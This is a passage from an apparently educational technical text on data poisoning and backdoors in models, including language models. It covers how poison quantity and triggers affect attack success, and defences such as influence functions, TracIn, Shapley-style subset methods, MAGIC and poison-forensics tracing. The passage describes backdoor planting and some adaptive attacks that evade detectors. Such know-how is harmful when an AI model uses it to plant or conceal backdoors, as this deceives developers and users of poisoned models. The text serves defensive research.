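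The experiment suggests that larger models learn or retain such a backdoor more easily. It can't show whether the effect depends on the amount of poisoned data or its percentage, because all three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned data. The attack still had some success on the 4-billion-parameter model when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

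The content of each sample matters as well as the number. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that poisons particular tasks with as few as ten examples, compared samples that mentioned the attacker's chosen name or phrase once with samples that mentioned it five times. In the setting where the name or phrase was always the same, the average success rate was 26.0% with one mention and 57.7% with five. Models poisoned with fewer samples can also be harder to detect. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an audit detected 11 of 36 models poisoned with 10 samples and 23 of 36 poisoned with 50.

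### When the percentage matters

Draganov and colleagues got a different result for their scattered poison. They trained Gemma 3 to favour Catholicism, using datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 samples with varying shares of poison. When the share was 40% in both datasets, doubling the number of poisoned samples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference to how well the poison worked.

The choice of instructions also had a large effect. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism more than 50% of the time. With the same number of answers to more constrained instructions, it did so less than 20% of the time. An open-ended answer probably leaves more room for a slant.

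Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a given poisoning rate, the resulting preference was about equally strong at every model size, even though the largest model had about 20 times as much training data as the smallest, and so about 20 times as much poison. This also suggests that the amount of poison alone doesn't decide the outcome, but it is weaker evidence than Draganov and colleagues' comparison because model size changed too. Graf and colleagues also found that larger models lost more of the preference in clean fine-tuning, the reverse of what the agent experiments suggest for backdoors.

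General damage to a model also depends on the percentage of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) start with a model trained to the lowest possible loss on clean data, then add a small share ε of poison. Under standard smoothness assumptions, they prove that the parameters move by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to ε², and halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The loss on an attacker's target generally isn't at its minimum, so it can change in direct proportion to ε. This helps explain how targeted poison can work without lowering accuracy. In Halder and colleagues' own language models, the damage followed a different power of ε, which varied with model size and training time.

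### Why a trigger may make the difference

Clarke and colleagues offer a formula that may explain part of the contrast. It comes from a simple regression in which the model can attribute the attacker's behaviour either to the trigger or to the kind of task in the poisoned samples:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

- L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1.
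- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples.
- q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1.
- a and c are constants for how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task (a) or the trigger (c).

As an illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. L is then about 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, and rises to about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean samples are added. In a matching experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The trigger was the name Michael in the prompt. The model never responded to the trigger in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, but did so 72% of the time when 100,000 clean lists were added.

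As the amount of clean data grows, the last term in the formula shrinks towards zero and L approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues observed the same pattern.

Without a trigger, the model has no feature that reliably separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, so it learns one compromise between them. If 40% of the answers lean towards Catholicism, the compromise is the same whether the dataset has 5,000 or 10,000 samples. This would account for Draganov and colleagues' result, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by running the same attack with and without a trigger while varying the number and percentage of poisoned samples separately. Their comparison also covered just one subject, one model and two dataset sizes.

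The formula can't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also found that more clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once training batches contained less than one poisoned sample on average. Souly and colleagues' largest models saw about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so their batches must have averaged far less than one poisoned sample, yet the models still learned the backdoor. The results may differ because of the behaviour, the stage of training or the training method.

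A defender who tests a suspicious set of samples by training a model on that set alone may miss a backdoor. In the German experiment, the 5,000 poisoned lists had no visible effect by themselves but created a working backdoor when combined with the clean lists.

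## Measuring the influence of one training sample on one prediction

The most direct way to find out what a training sample did to a prediction is to delete the sample, train the model again and compare the results. Leave-one-out influence puts a number on that comparison:

I(z) = L(target; θ₋z) − L(target; θ)

- z is the training sample.
- θ is the set of parameters that training produces from the full dataset, and θ₋z is the set it produces without z.
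- L(target; ·) is the loss on the target, computed with the label that the full model predicts.

A positive value means the model becomes less confident in its prediction when z is removed, so z supported that prediction. A negative value means z reduced the model's confidence in it. The formula uses the predicted label because the aim is to explain the model's prediction, and because the investigator may not know the true label.

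Computing leave-one-out influence for every sample in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,000 extra training runs, so most other methods approximate it. But even the exact value can mislead someone who is looking for poisoned samples.

### Five poisoned samples in the nearest-mean classifier

Suppose the attacker in the nearest-mean example, whose target is at 4.45, adds five samples at 6, all labelled B. B's mean falls from 8 to (24 + 30) ÷ 8 = 6.75, the boundary moves from 5 to 4.375, and the target switches from A to B. For this classifier, the position of the boundary is easier to follow than the loss:

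| Samples removed | Boundary | Prediction for the target at 4.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.375 | B |
| Any one poisoned sample | 4.429 | B |
| Clean A sample at 1 | 4.625 | A |
| Clean A sample at 2 | 4.375 | B |
| Clean A sample at 3 | 4.125 | B |
| Clean B sample at 7, 8 or 9 | 4.357, 4.286 or 4.214 | B |
| Any two poisoned samples | 4.5 | A |
| All five poisoned samples | 5 | A |

Removing the sample at 1 corrects the prediction by raising A's mean from 2 to 2.5. No other single removal does this, yet the sample is clean and correctly labelled. High influence therefore doesn't show that a sample is poisoned. A defender who deleted the most influential sample would get the right answer for this target, but would lose a good sample and keep all the poisoned ones. The model would still misclassify inputs between 4.625 and 5.

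Single-sample scores also miss the combined effect of several poisoned samples. Removing one poisoned sample moves the boundary by only 0.054, because the other four keep B's mean low. Removing all five moves it by 0.625, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Removing any two corrects the prediction for this target, but a defender who removes only poisoned samples must remove all five to return the boundary to 5.

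One response is to search for sets of training samples instead of single samples. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, Han and Ghosh (2020) look for the smallest set whose removal changes a prediction. They tested an approximate search on a classifier of dogs and fish, with 500 training images of each and five targets. After they poisoned the data, the sets were smaller, and in the case they illustrate, the poisoned image was listed first.

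The nearest-mean example behaves the same way. In the clean model, changing the target's class requires removing at least three samples (for instance, those at 3, 8 and 9). In the poisoned model, removing one is enough, but that sample is the clean one at 1. A small set of such samples is a reason to look closer because it shows that the prediction depends on very little data, but the samples in it may not be poisoned.

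### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result from a single trained model. They come from classical statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to the study of neural networks in 2017. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training stops where the average gradient over the n samples is zero, so the samples' pulls on the parameters cancel out.
2. Removing z takes its share, (1/n)∇L(z), out of the average. The remaining pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters start to move.
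3. As they move, the gradient changes at a rate given by the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The pulls balance again after a move Δθ for which HΔθ = (1/n)∇L(z), so Δθ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. A small move Δθ changes the target's loss by about ∇L(target) · Δθ.

Together these give

I(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The right-hand gradient measures how sensitive the sample's loss is to the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a change in the parameters. The left-hand gradient measures how much this change affects the target.

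The nearest-mean classifier is simple enough to check this by hand, using the boundary's position in place of the target's loss. Each class mean minimises half the average squared distance to the samples in its class. At B's mean, a poisoned sample at 6 has a gradient of 6.75 − 6 = 0.75. Dividing by the eight B samples gives an estimated shift of 0.094 in the mean and 0.047 in the boundary, close to the true boundary shift of 0.054. For the clean sample at 1, the estimated boundary shift is 0.167 and the true shift is 0.25.

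The estimate for the whole group is much worse. The usual way to predict the effect of removing several samples is to add up their separate influences, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) also describes. For the five poisoned samples, that gives 0.234, little more than a third of the true 0.625. The formula leaves the weight of the remaining samples unchanged after each removal, but each of them actually counts for more.

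The method needs no retraining, but the defender must have the final parameters and the training data, and must compute one gradient per sample. The main difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Researchers therefore use compact approximations of it. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is generally true of a neural network.

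### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of analysing its end point. A gradient step on sample z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the target's loss by η times the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(target) · ∇L(z). The dot product is positive when a step that helps the model fit z also helps it give its answer on the target. Adding up the steps that used z gives the score:

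TracIn(z) ≈ Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(target; θₜ₋₁) · ∇L(z; θₜ₋₁)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, θₜ₋₁ is the set of parameters just before that step, and b is the batch size.

Saving the parameters at every step would take too much space. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a more practical version, in which the developer saves a few copies of the model (checkpoints) during training, along with their learning rates. The sum then covers every training sample at each checkpoint. Ten checkpoints and 100,000 samples require a million sample gradients, but no Hessian or retraining.

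TracIn credits a sample with what the model learned from it at the time, even if the model would have learned the same from other samples, so it estimates something slightly different from leave-one-out influence. This is an advantage when several poisoned samples have the same effect, because each gets a share of the credit.

Both TracIn and influence functions give low scores to samples with a low loss, because a sample's gradient shrinks as the model learns to fit it. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this with a classifier trained on 10,000 clean photographs of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled the same as the aeroplanes. The zeros taught the model to classify other handwritten zeros, yet the existing estimators consistently failed to rank them as influential for those predictions. Correcting the scores for the size of the loss improved the ranking by up to 25 times on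 a measure that combines precision and recall. The same problem probably affects backdoor samples, since a trigger makes them easy for the model to fit.

### Models trained on random subsets

Measured one at a time, the five poisoned samples each have little influence because the other four are still in the training data. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2022) reports the same result for an image classifier with 50 backdoor samples among 50,000 training images. Training on a random half of the data did not change the score the model gave the attacker's label, so no single sample mattered to the full model. The score dropped only with smaller subsets.

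Their solution is to measure a sample's effect in subsets of many sizes and take the average:

AME(z) = E[U(S + z) − U(S)]

U(S) is the score that a model trained on subset S gives to the prediction in question, and E is the average over random subsets that leave out z. For each subset, a probability p is picked at random, and each sample other than z is included with that probability. AME stands for average marginal effect.

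If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the AME equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. With N training samples it is

Shapley(z) = Σ_S [U(S + z) − U(S)] ÷ [N × C(N−1, |S|)],

where the sum runs over every subset S without z, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S.

In the nearest-mean example, U is 1 if the target is assigned to B and 0 if it is assigned to A. The six clean samples stay fixed, and only the set of poisoned samples varies. With three poisoned samples, the boundary is at 4.5 and the target is in A. Adding a fourth switches it to B. If the five poisoned samples are added in random order, each is equally likely to be the fourth, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero on the prediction, because the other four are enough to keep the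 target in B.

Calculating an exact Shapley value for one of N training samples requires about 2ᴺ trained models. Lin and colleagues instead train a limited number of models on random subsets, record each model's training samples and its score on the target, and fit a linear formula with one coefficient per sample. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. If only k of the N samples affect the prediction, this method needs a number of models roughly proportional to k log N. The defender has to store the models and a list of each one's training samples, but can reuse them for any later prediction. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are also formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

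To limit false alarms, the researchers added dummy variables that could not have affected any model, and flagged only samples whose coefficients stood out from the dummies'. They trained each subset model from scratch in some experiments and fine-tuned the full model on the subset in others to save time. The table shows results averaged over several wrong predictions per attack, and the number of models comes from the researchers' formula.

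| Attack | Poisoned sources | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 of 4,960 images | about 980, from scratch | 96.1% | 100% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | about 12,500, from scratch | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Same | same | about 18,700, fine-tuned | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | about 2,500, from scratch | 95.3% | 58.8% |
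| Same | same | about 15,000, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| Wrong labels, EMNIST handwriting | 10 of 3,578 users | about 1,900, from scratch | 100% | 78.9% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet photographs | 5 of 5,025 web addresses | about 740, fine-tuned | 100% | 78.0% |
| Backdoor, Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 users | about 2,600, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Nearly everything the method flagged was poisoned, though it missed up to 46% of the poison. In the last three attacks, it identified the users or web addresses that had supplied the poison rather than individual samples, which makes the search much smaller. The Amazon data, for example, contained only 1,000 users but about a million reviews, of which 1,030 were poisoned.

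The scores are also specific to the prediction being investigated. When Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in one dataset, using 20 images for each, their method identified the images that had planted the backdoor responsible for each error, with a precision of 96–97% and a recall of 66–90%. A detector based on clustering grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, along with many clean ones.

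These results depend on the poison being a small part of the data, so they provide little evidence about an attack like Draganov and colleagues' scattered poison, which made up 40% of the training set in some experiments. Training thousands of models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model.

### Are influence estimates too fragile to trust?

The main criticism of influence functions is that they don't predict what happens in deep networks. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Basu and colleagues argued that the estimates miss effects that build up during training and complex dependencies between samples. According to Chen and colleagues, estimates from the scalable methods have often agreed poorly with the results of actual retraining.

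The usual test of agreement is the linear datamodeling score. The tester picks random groups of training samples, predicts how removing each group would change the loss on a target, and retrains without each group to measure the actual change. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the two rank the groups in the same order and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

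Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, trace part of the disagreement to the training, since two runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random parameters or see the samples in a different order. The expected squared error of any estimate f̂ of an outcome f then has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce only the first part. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second by fixing all the random choices. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which is usually the right question for someone investigating a suspicious prediction.

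MAGIC computes the influence function exactly. It gives each training sample a weight and differentiates the target's loss with respect to those weights, working backwards through every step of the training run. It doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, and it doesn't need a Hessian at the end. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted effects of removing random groups of 1% of the data had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual effects, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma 2B, a language model, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

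This is good evidence that the formula works and that the failures came from crude approximations of it. But the exact method requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the weights have small and regular effects, and many standard training procedures must be modified to achieve this. Chen and colleagues note that each prediction also needs a separate pass back through training, which takes an amount of computation comparable to the training itself. They reduce the computation by combining several predictions in one pass and reconstructing approximate scores for each. In their experiments, on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, this outperformed the other methods that were practical to run.

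| Method | Extra training | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per training sample | Training data and settings |
| Influence functions | None | Training data, final parameters, approximate Hessian |
| TracIn | None | Training data, several checkpoints, learning rates |
| Random subsets | Hundreds to thousands of runs, reusable for later predictions | Subset models and the list of samples each one saw |
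| MAGIC | About the cost of one run per prediction | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly |

Even a correlation of 0.96 doesn't guarantee that MAGIC would predict the effect of removing all of an attack's poisoned samples. If 50 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, a random 1% of the data contains 0.5 poisoned samples on average, so the test almost never removes them as a group. MAGIC also adds up the influences of single samples, and in the nearest-mean example that recovered only about a third of the group's effect.

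### Scaling to language models

In a language model, the gradient for a single sample has as many entries as the model has parameters, often billions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe how attribution software gets around this. For one layer of the network, the gradient of a text with T tokens is

G = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ,

where aₜ is the layer's input at token t and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Software can store these two lists of vectors and compute the dot product of two gradients from them, without ever building the full table G.

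It can also shrink the vectors by multiplying them by random matrices, which roughly preserves dot products. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the largest layers that Liu and colleagues analysed have gradients with 68 million entries. Reducing each of the two vectors to 64 numbers leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation of the Hessian, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients.

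G is a sum over tokens, so some scores can also be split by token to show which words in a training text mattered. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model had to complete a sentence about the city where Michael Jordan went to school. EK-FAC gave its highest score to the first part of the city's name in a training paragraph that stated the fact.

With these techniques, they ran gradient comparison and two Hessian-based methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters. For the largest model, four H200 processors compared gradients for about seven 512-token training texts per second. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take the four processors about nine years, or 4,000 processors a little over three days. A large developer could do this, but it would be expensive as a routine check.

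Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measure influence in reverse, by estimating how a model's fit to its training data would change if it had also learned from its own output. They adjust the model with gradient steps towards and away from the generated text, then measure how the loss on each training sample changes. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data.

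### How accurate the scores are

Liu and colleagues also compared scores with real leave-one-out results. They continued training three language models on 512 short texts, then repeated the run 50 times, each time without one text. For each of 64 test texts, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The table gives the average correlation and the time each method took to score all 64 test texts.

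| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, reduced gradients | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
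| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

AdamW-influence follows a sample's effect through the later training steps, accounting for AdamW, the usual procedure for updating a language model's parameters. TrackStar compares reduced gradients at the end of training. The methods that follow the training run did best, but they ran out of memory on the larger models unless they used only part of each gradient. A correlation of 0.4 is enough to narrow a search, but not to blame a particular document for a prediction.

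The test has limits. Several members of the team also helped devise AdamW-influence. The training run was only 16 steps long, and no one has comparable leave-one-out results for the full pretraining of a large model. All the samples were ordinary Wikipedia text, so the correlations may not carry over to poisoned samples.

### Text and embedding similarity as rivals

Another way to look for the source of an output is to search the training data for similar text. This takes much less computation than estimating influence, but it does not measure influence. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding similarity compares the representations that a model computes for two texts, so it can match texts with similar meanings but different wording.

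*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with gradient-based attribution on several practical tasks. In the task closest to finding poison, fewer than 100 unsafe samples were hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations, and the methods had to find them using other unsafe examples as the reference. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, in this task, below 0.01 for a random one.

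With Llama 3.1 8B, embedding similarity scored 0.989, and the best gradient method, LESS, scored 0.627. When the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, the scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372. Both methods did not reliably separate the refusals from unsafe samples that resembled them in style. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them.

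Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with wrong ones, so that matching words was no longer enough to find them. With Pythia 1B, the gradient method LESS ranked 50% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for embedding similarity and 31% for BM25. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, embedding similarity and the best gradient method both reached 63%, while BM25 stayed at 31%.

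The right method for investigating poisoning probably depends on the attack. If a model misbehaves after an unusual phrase, a plain text search for that phrase could find every poisoned document that contains it, with very little compute. Searching for similar text would help little against Draganov and colleagues' scattered poison, which doesn't openly mention its subject. Gradient-based methods could in principle still detect such samples, but the benchmarks by Liu and colleagues and by Jiao and colleagues don't test them on deliberately planted poison.

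## Tracing a wrong prediction back to the samples that caused it

Poison forensics starts after an attack has worked, when someone has noticed a wrong prediction and the developer still has the model and its training data. The investigator tries to find the samples responsible, which may lead to the supplier who sent them or the server where someone inserted them. Tracing the samples to their source requires reliable records of where each one came from. Identifying them also requires high precision, because a false alarm can lead to an accusation against an honest supplier.

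Influence scores for single samples are poorly suited to tracing a wrong prediction, because poisoned samples work as a group. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested influence functions on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier and reported precision and recall below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

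### Ruling out innocent samples

Shan and Zhao, who later released Nightshade, worked with their colleagues on a method that searches for groups of samples it can rule out. It has five steps:

1. Calculate how each training sample would push the model's parameters if the model had to forget it. This is the gradient of the sample's loss after replacing its label with a "no knowledge" answer that gives every class the same probability. The method uses only the final layer's parameters, and for large models a random 1% of those is enough.
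2. Split the samples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one cluster. The investigator briefly fine-tunes the copy on all the training data, with the "no knowledge" answer for that cluster and the original labels for everything else. This approximates retraining without the cluster.
4. Compare the loss on the wrong prediction before and after unlearning, using the wrong label as the answer. If the loss doesn't rise, the model makes the same mistake without that cluster, so the investigator sets the cluster aside as innocent.
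5. Split the remaining samples again and repeat until no cluster can be ruled out. The samples that remain are the suspects.

In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, the average loss on the wrong prediction was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. After the model unlearned an innocent cluster, the loss was 0.02 (98%). After it unlearned a poisoned cluster, the loss was 6.91 (0.1%).

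The nearest-mean classifier with five poisoned samples at 6 shows why it helps to test samples in groups. Removing only the clean A sample at 1 corrects the prediction, so testing that sample alone would wrongly identify it as the cause. Removing all three A samples leaves the classifier with no class A, so it still assigns the target to B. Removing the clean B samples at 7, 8 and 9 moves the boundary from 4.375 to 4, which puts the target farther inside B. Of the three groups, only the five poisoned samples return the target to A when removed. But the result depends on the clustering, because a cluster containing only the sample at 1 would still be wrongly identified as the cause.

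Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong predictions for each:

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, yellow square | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Same | ImageNet photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Backdoor, optimised trigger | VGGFace faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
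| Backdoor, real eyeglasses | Wenger faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label backdoor | EMBER malware | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |
| Clean-label, Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Same | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Clean-label, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Same | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |

The first four attacks poisoned about 10% of the training data. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor, that is about 5,000 images, and a precision of 99.5% means the method also flagged about 25 clean ones. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisoned samples, which lay closer to the clean ones. Tracing Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds on average, compared with 3.2 for the backdoor, but the results were almost as good.

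The poisoned samples that the method missed seem to have had little effect on the attack. In the eyeglasses attack, retraining without them lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, while retraining without the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02 points.

Shan and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. When they moved the optimised-trigger attack's poison closer to the clean samples' gradients, precision and recall stayed above 95%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. Even with half the training data poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

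An investigator also needs to know whether poisoning caused the error. Shan and colleagues expect an ordinary mistake or an adversarial example to depend on fine details of the decision boundary, so that unlearning either of the first two clusters would disturb it. If the first round can't rule out either cluster, the method stops without attributing the error to any samples. It did so correctly for all 2,000 adversarial examples and 500 ordinary errors they tested.

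### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd still score samples one at a time, but they correct the scores' bias against samples that the model already fits well. These samples have small gradients, which lowers their scores. Poisoned samples are often affected because they reinforce one another, so the model often fits them early and very well. In the experiment with frogs, aeroplanes and handwritten zeros, the typical loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on many of the photographs.

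The correction divides every gradient by its own length, leaving only its direction. In TracIn's formula, this turns each dot product into a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

GAS(z) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) cos(∇L(target; θₜ₋₁), ∇L(z; θₜ₋₁))

Gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) sums the cosine similarity between a training sample's gradient and the target's over the saved checkpoints. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1 at some checkpoint. A poisoned sample's gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, while a clean sample's has length 2 and a similarity of 0.1. TracIn uses the dot products, which are 0.009 and 0.2, so it ranks the clean sample far higher. GAS uses only the cosine similarities, so it ranks the poisoned sample higher.

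The correction also discards some information, because a sample with a large gradient moves the parameters further. GAS is therefore better suited to ranking suspect samples than to predicting the effect of removing them.

A second version normalises each layer separately. In one backdoor experiment, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. This imbalance could hide a signal in the layers between them.

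### Recognising a target

GAS can also help find the target, if the defender has a set of inputs to check. For an ordinary input, the scores of the training samples form a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For a target, a small group of samples scores far above the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each sample stands out:

anomaly(z) = (GAS(z) − median) ÷ Q

Q measures the spread of the scores using the gaps between pairs of scores. The poisoned samples' extreme scores would distort the mean and standard deviation, which are the usual choices. The method then ranks the inputs by their κ-th highest anomaly score. If κ is 10, an input ranks high only when at least ten training samples have an unusually strong influence on it, so one odd sample isn't enough. An attack with fewer than κ poisoned samples is much harder to detect.

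The ranking was almost perfect for a speech backdoor, an image backdoor and a text-poisoning attack. For a clean-label image attack with one target, the target ranked first about three times out of four.

Once the defender has a likely target, they delete the training samples with the highest anomaly scores, retrain, and repeat until the prediction changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the average shares of poisoned and clean samples removed. The last two columns here are approximate values calculated from those averages.

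| Attack | Poisoned samples | Recall | Clean samples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 30 per digit | 98.4% | 2 of 3,000 | 93% |
| Image backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 87.6% | 49 of 9,850 | 73% |
| Text poisoning, film reviews | 50 | 99.6% | 13 of 67,349 | 79% |
| Clean-label images, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 65.1% | 5 of 24,950 | 87% |

The precision is lower than Shan and colleagues', but the poison was much rarer, at no more than 1.5% of the data. Removing a few dozen clean samples does little harm when the aim is to repair the model, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Wrongly flagging those samples would matter more if the investigator meant to accuse whoever supplied them.

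The procedure continues until it corrects the target's prediction, but some poisoned samples may remain. In the nearest-mean example, removing any two of the five poisoned samples was enough to correct the target's prediction. Repairing the prediction for one triggered input cut the attack success rate on other triggered inputs from 90.5% to 11.9% in the image backdoor and from 100% to 4.7% in the speech backdoor.

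Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to struggle when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned samples are then too common to stand out. Shan and colleagues' method worked at that level, so the two methods could complement each other. An attack whose samples are no more influential than clean ones would also escape detection. To test this, Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the clean-label image attack to keep its GAS scores low. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding the poison fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

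### Unbalanced data

In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) took an unbalanced sample of 20,431 training images from CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size. They put a trigger into 10% of the sample and chose one of the larger classes as the attacker's label. Shan and colleagues' method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. GAS flagged 19.1% of the clean images, using a clustering step that Jia and colleagues added to classify images from its scores. With nine clean images for every poisoned one, a false positive rate of 19% means that only about 37% of the flagged images are poisoned.

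The likely cause is that clean samples from a large class push the model towards their label for almost any input, including the target. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second influence score for each sample, using an unrelated input with the same label, such as an image of random pixels. Poisoned samples should score high for the target and low for the unrelated input, while clean samples from the large class should score high for both.

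With the second score, the false positive rate fell to 0.8%, and the method missed 0.5% of the poisoned samples. This was a single test by the team that proposed the correction, so it doesn't establish how much imbalance each method can tolerate. But real datasets are often unbalanced, and a precision of 37% would be too low to identify the samples responsible for a wrong prediction.

### Tracing a client in federated learning

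Jia and colleagues designed the second score for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the change in parameters, and the server combines these updates. Because the server never sees the training samples, an investigator can trace an attack only to a client.

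The server must store the shared model and the clients' updates from some rounds, such as every tenth. After a wrong prediction, it calculates two TracIn-style scores for each client, one for the mispredicted input and one for an unrelated input, using the client's update in place of a sample's gradient. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats a group as suspect if its average score on the mispredicted input is positive. It then divides each suspect group's second score by its first, and attributes the wrong prediction to the groups whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the suspects combined.

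Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on each of five datasets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Their method classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 cases. In the other four, it flagged at most three honest clients as malicious and missed at most an eighth of the malicious ones. Shan and colleagues' method, adapted to clients and given access to the clients' private data, wrongly flagged up to 37.5% of the honest ones.

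The stored updates took up 3 to 22 gigabytes for these small models. Storage grows in proportion to the model's size, the number of clients and the number of saved rounds, so it could be a serious obstacle for a large language model. The updates could also expose private information if someone later broke into the server.

The rule for assigning blame flags at least one group of suspects whenever there are any, even if there was no attack. This is because the combined ratio is an average over the suspect groups, so at least one group always falls at or below it. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger too small to work, the method flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones.

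A separate check is meant to keep the server from blaming anyone for an ordinary error. If the two scores are similar in every suspect group, the error is probably ordinary. The check correctly recognised 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

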